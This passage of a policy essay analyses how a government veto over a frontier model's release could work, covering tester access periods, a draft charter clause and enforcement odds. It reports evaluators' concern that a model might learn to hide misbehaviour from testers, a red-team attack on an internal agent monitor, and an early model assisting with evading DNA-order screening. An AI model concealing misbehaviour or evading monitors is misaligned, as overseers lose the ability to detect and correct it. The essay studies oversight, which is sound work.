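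Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should normally get at least 20 business days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that they often get far less. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, for example, had about a week. According to the paper, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

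miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the access times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI system did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the details need some caution. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments would have taken too long. The longest recent access on the list was METR's for GPT-5, which began four weeks before release.

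A 20-business-day period would not necessarily delay a launch by much. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one outside test. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A 20-business-day period starting on 26 October would have delayed the release by about a week.

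Those updated versions create a drafting problem, because the company may release a different model from the one a tester approved. Restarting the review period after every change would solve this but also penalize developers for fixing flaws. Tarnbrook's charter could instead add five business days for a safety fix, roughly what SecureBio had for the November versions, and restart the full period if the company makes the model more capable.

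Even 20 days is short compared with the time other regulators get. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, says a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to deny approval to an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962.

### What the testers can see

Tarnbrook now gives proper notice and sends the government a summary of its tests, in which Heron refused every dangerous request. The summary is accurate, but it describes the finished product, in which a separate filter blocks questions about pathogens before Heron answers them.

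SecureBio's test shows what such a summary can miss. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The versions with full safeguards refused every time. With the biological filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters, so a tester who saw only the finished product would not have found the earlier problem.

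The US government already gets models with reduced safeguards for testing. By May 2026 its testing centre, CAISI, had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements also allow tests after release. A charter could make this kind of access enforceable in court.

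Testers also have to be free to report what they find. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI didn't block any, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In November, Apollo agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months under a different restriction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

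Anthropic can likewise require redactions from the six METR employees now working in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Developers have good reasons to keep some findings out of public reports, because describing a flaw can help attackers. Those reasons mostly don't apply to confidential reports to the government, so Tarnbrook's charter should let the testers tell the government everything.

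The charter also needs a rule for missing information. Without one, Tarnbrook gains by withholding a bad result, because an official with no evidence of danger will find it hard to refuse the release. If missing information means automatic refusal, the company has a strong reason to supply it. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models in a similar way, by asking for more data. The charter should list the required information in advance, though, so that an official can't delay Heron indefinitely by asking new questions.

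### Expert assessment

Even with full access, the testers might miss the danger. METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested OpenAI would catch worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR said ordinary testing before release could not settle whether it had, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

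Some evaluators have started working inside the companies for this reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

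The paper recommends continuous assessment, which would have helped a great deal at Tarnbrook. Testers who were on site when training finished in January would have had three months with Heron instead of four weeks, and would have seen the engineers start using it.

The veto needs people who know enough to do this work, and drafting can't supply them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who understand how evaluations go wrong and are independent, which includes owning no equity in the company. Few people probably meet both conditions.

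### The decision

The testers report that Heron probably gives dangerous help, though one of them disagrees. Tarnbrook's chief executive calls the White House to say that each week of delay costs $50 million and that a competitor will launch on Monday. Someone there signs a one-line letter consenting to the release, and later nobody can find out why.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an identifiable person should be responsible for each important decision, and that the decision should be recorded before anyone acts on it. If that person overrides a warning, the record should show it. These rules would not guarantee that the person has the courage to act. The paper's example is the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest powers before the bank collapsed.

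Officials may also hesitate because most alarms are false. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and testers flag 70% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, they will flag 13 of every 100 models, including nine or ten harmless ones. Many people would be justifiably angry if an official vetoed all 13.

The veto works better if the official has options between approving and refusing a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before they authorise a model. OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra took a week at most, so a conditional refusal need not delay a release for long.

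Published criteria would help the official resist pressure and help the company predict the decision, but they have to be specific. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", mainly because it had become less certain after recent incidents, and released the model. An official told only to refuse models with "unacceptable risk" would have little idea how to respond to that change.

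### A better clause

Putting these repairs together gives something like this:

> 1. The Company may not deploy a covered model without the written consent of the Under Secretary.
> 2. "Deploy" means to let anyone, including the Company's own staff and software, use a model outside an isolated test, or to give a copy of its weights to anyone else, including a subsidiary.
> 3. Every new model is covered unless the outside testers find that it falls below all the published thresholds. An update needs new consent if it raises the model's score on a listed test by more than a tenth, weakens a safeguard or adds permissions.
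> 4. The Company must give 20 business days' notice. The period starts when the testers have the model, a version without safeguards and all the listed information. A safety fix adds five business days, and any other material change restarts the period.
> 5. The testers may report anything they learn to the Under Secretary, who must refuse consent if listed information is missing.
> 6. The Under Secretary must apply the published criteria and give signed, written reasons. Silence at the end of the period counts as consent to a hosted release and as refusal of anything else.
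> 7. The Under Secretary may withdraw consent on the same criteria. The Company must then stop all use of the model within 24 hours.
> 8. Nobody may export a covered model's weights without two keys. An outside custodian holds one of them until the Under Secretary consents.

The rule on silence is a compromise. Without it, the government could block Tarnbrook's products by ignoring its letters. A government that misses its deadline can still switch off a hosted model, but this is much harder with the other two kinds of deployment.

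### If Tarnbrook goes ahead anyway

Suppose the Under Secretary refuses consent on Thursday 29 April and Tarnbrook deploys Heron on Friday morning.

If the release is hosted, the government can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery for an emergency order. Once the judge signs it, Tarnbrook can cut off every user within minutes, and anyone can check by trying to log in. If Tarnbrook kept serving customers, it would be in open contempt of court. The order can't take back instructions that Heron has already given users, so a weekend's delay could still matter.

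With an open-weight release, thousands of people may have copied the file before a judge reads the papers. A clause like U.S. Steel's, which makes any act without consent void from the start, would not help much. Voiding a sale works because it changes who owns the thing sold, and the buyer can return it. Downloading Heron doesn't take it away from Tarnbrook, so there is nothing to return. The court could order websites to remove the file. It might also find that Tarnbrook had no power to license the weights, which would deter respectable companies from using them but not someone who wants a biological weapon.

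Recalls work better for physical products than for Heron. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine containing a poisonous solvent. *Certified Safe* describes how the Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, though more than 100 people had already died. Each bottle they collected could no longer hurt anyone. Deleting a copy of Heron achieves very little while another copy exists, because anyone can duplicate the remaining one.

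That is why the clause includes a second key. Like Oracle's review of TikTok's updates under the rejected 2022 draft, it would stop the release without anybody having to go to court. An employee who had copied the weights before the custodian took over the key could still release them.

Internal deployment presents the government with a different problem, which is verifying compliance. If the judge orders Tarnbrook to stop using Heron and Tarnbrook says it has, nobody outside the company can tell whether that is true. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use among the main obstacles to any approval system. Even cooperative insiders can be slow to notice what is happening, as OpenAI's staff were before the attack on Hugging Face.

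Testers who can read the company's logs could check whether it has obeyed an order to stop. Developers can open up their internal models, at least for a while, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they each gave METR access to their most capable ones for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the order would not undo what Heron had already done. Code it had written would still be running in Tarnbrook's systems, and the company might have used its experiments to train the next model.

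### A rough calculation

The veto stops Heron only if five things happen: the clause covers the deployment, the government learns of it in time, the testers recognise the danger, the official refuses, and somebody enforces the refusal in time. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Hosted | Open-weight | Internal |
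|---|---|---|---|
| The clause covers it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The government learns in time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The testers recognise the danger | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The official refuses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Somebody enforces the refusal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **The veto works** | **27%** | **15%** | **7%** |

For the hosted release, the chance that all five steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 27%, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. If each step had a 90% chance, the overall chance would be only 59%. To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

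The weakest step is the best one to improve. If the official's willingness to refuse rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the hosted figure rises from 27% to about 41%. Perfect enforcement would raise it only to 30%. For open weights, a custodian who raised enforcement from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring the figure up to the original hosted level of 27%. For internal use, testers inside the company would help most, because they improve the government's chance of finding out.

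The calculation leaves out deterrence, which may be the veto's largest effect. Suppose Tarnbrook would otherwise deploy ten dangerous models, and the prospect of refusal leads it to fix or abandon five of them before asking. If the veto stops 27% of the other five, it prevents more than six of the ten dangerous deployments. A veto could also make the company's behavior worse, for instance by encouraging it to use a model internally, where the government is less likely to notice.

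The calculation also leaves out harmless models that the government blocks, so an official who refused every release would score 1.0 on willingness to act despite doing the job badly. It treats every outcome as a success or a failure, although a month's delay can be worth having. The numbers are easy to misuse if people guess each one separately. An official who has just read a clear report about a biological weapon is more likely than usual to refuse, so 0.6 may be too low when the testers are sure and too high when they disagree.

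### Developers outside the veto

Suppose the veto works and Heron stays off the market. In August another American company, which has never issued a special share, launches a model with the same abilities. The veto has kept those abilities off the market for about three months. That delay is of little use unless someone acts during it, for example by improving the checks that DNA suppliers run.

A refusal sometimes delays nothing because other models can already do the same thing, as Anthropic argued about the shutdown of Fable. The Under Secretary's criteria should therefore include how much a model adds to what people can already get. The comparison should cover only models that are already public, because otherwise every developer will say that a competitor is about to release something just as dangerous.

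A company also loses customers if it alone is subject to a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. If only careful developers accept a veto, careless ones may gain market share. Congress could avoid this by requiring the same terms of every large American developer, although the law would have to survive free-speech challenges. Tarnbrook's researchers could still resign and start a company abroad.

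An American charter does not bind a foreign developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes international bodies modelled on those for nuclear technology, but for now a government that wants to examine a foreign model mostly has to ask for access.

In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute could not count on testing American models before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, included evaluations by the institute. A week later, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. By 25 September, both companies were reportedly preparing to withhold new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with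 the institute before release, but dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). It isn't clear whether the request explains Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1. Either way, a British golden share in a British developer would not have given the institute access to that model.
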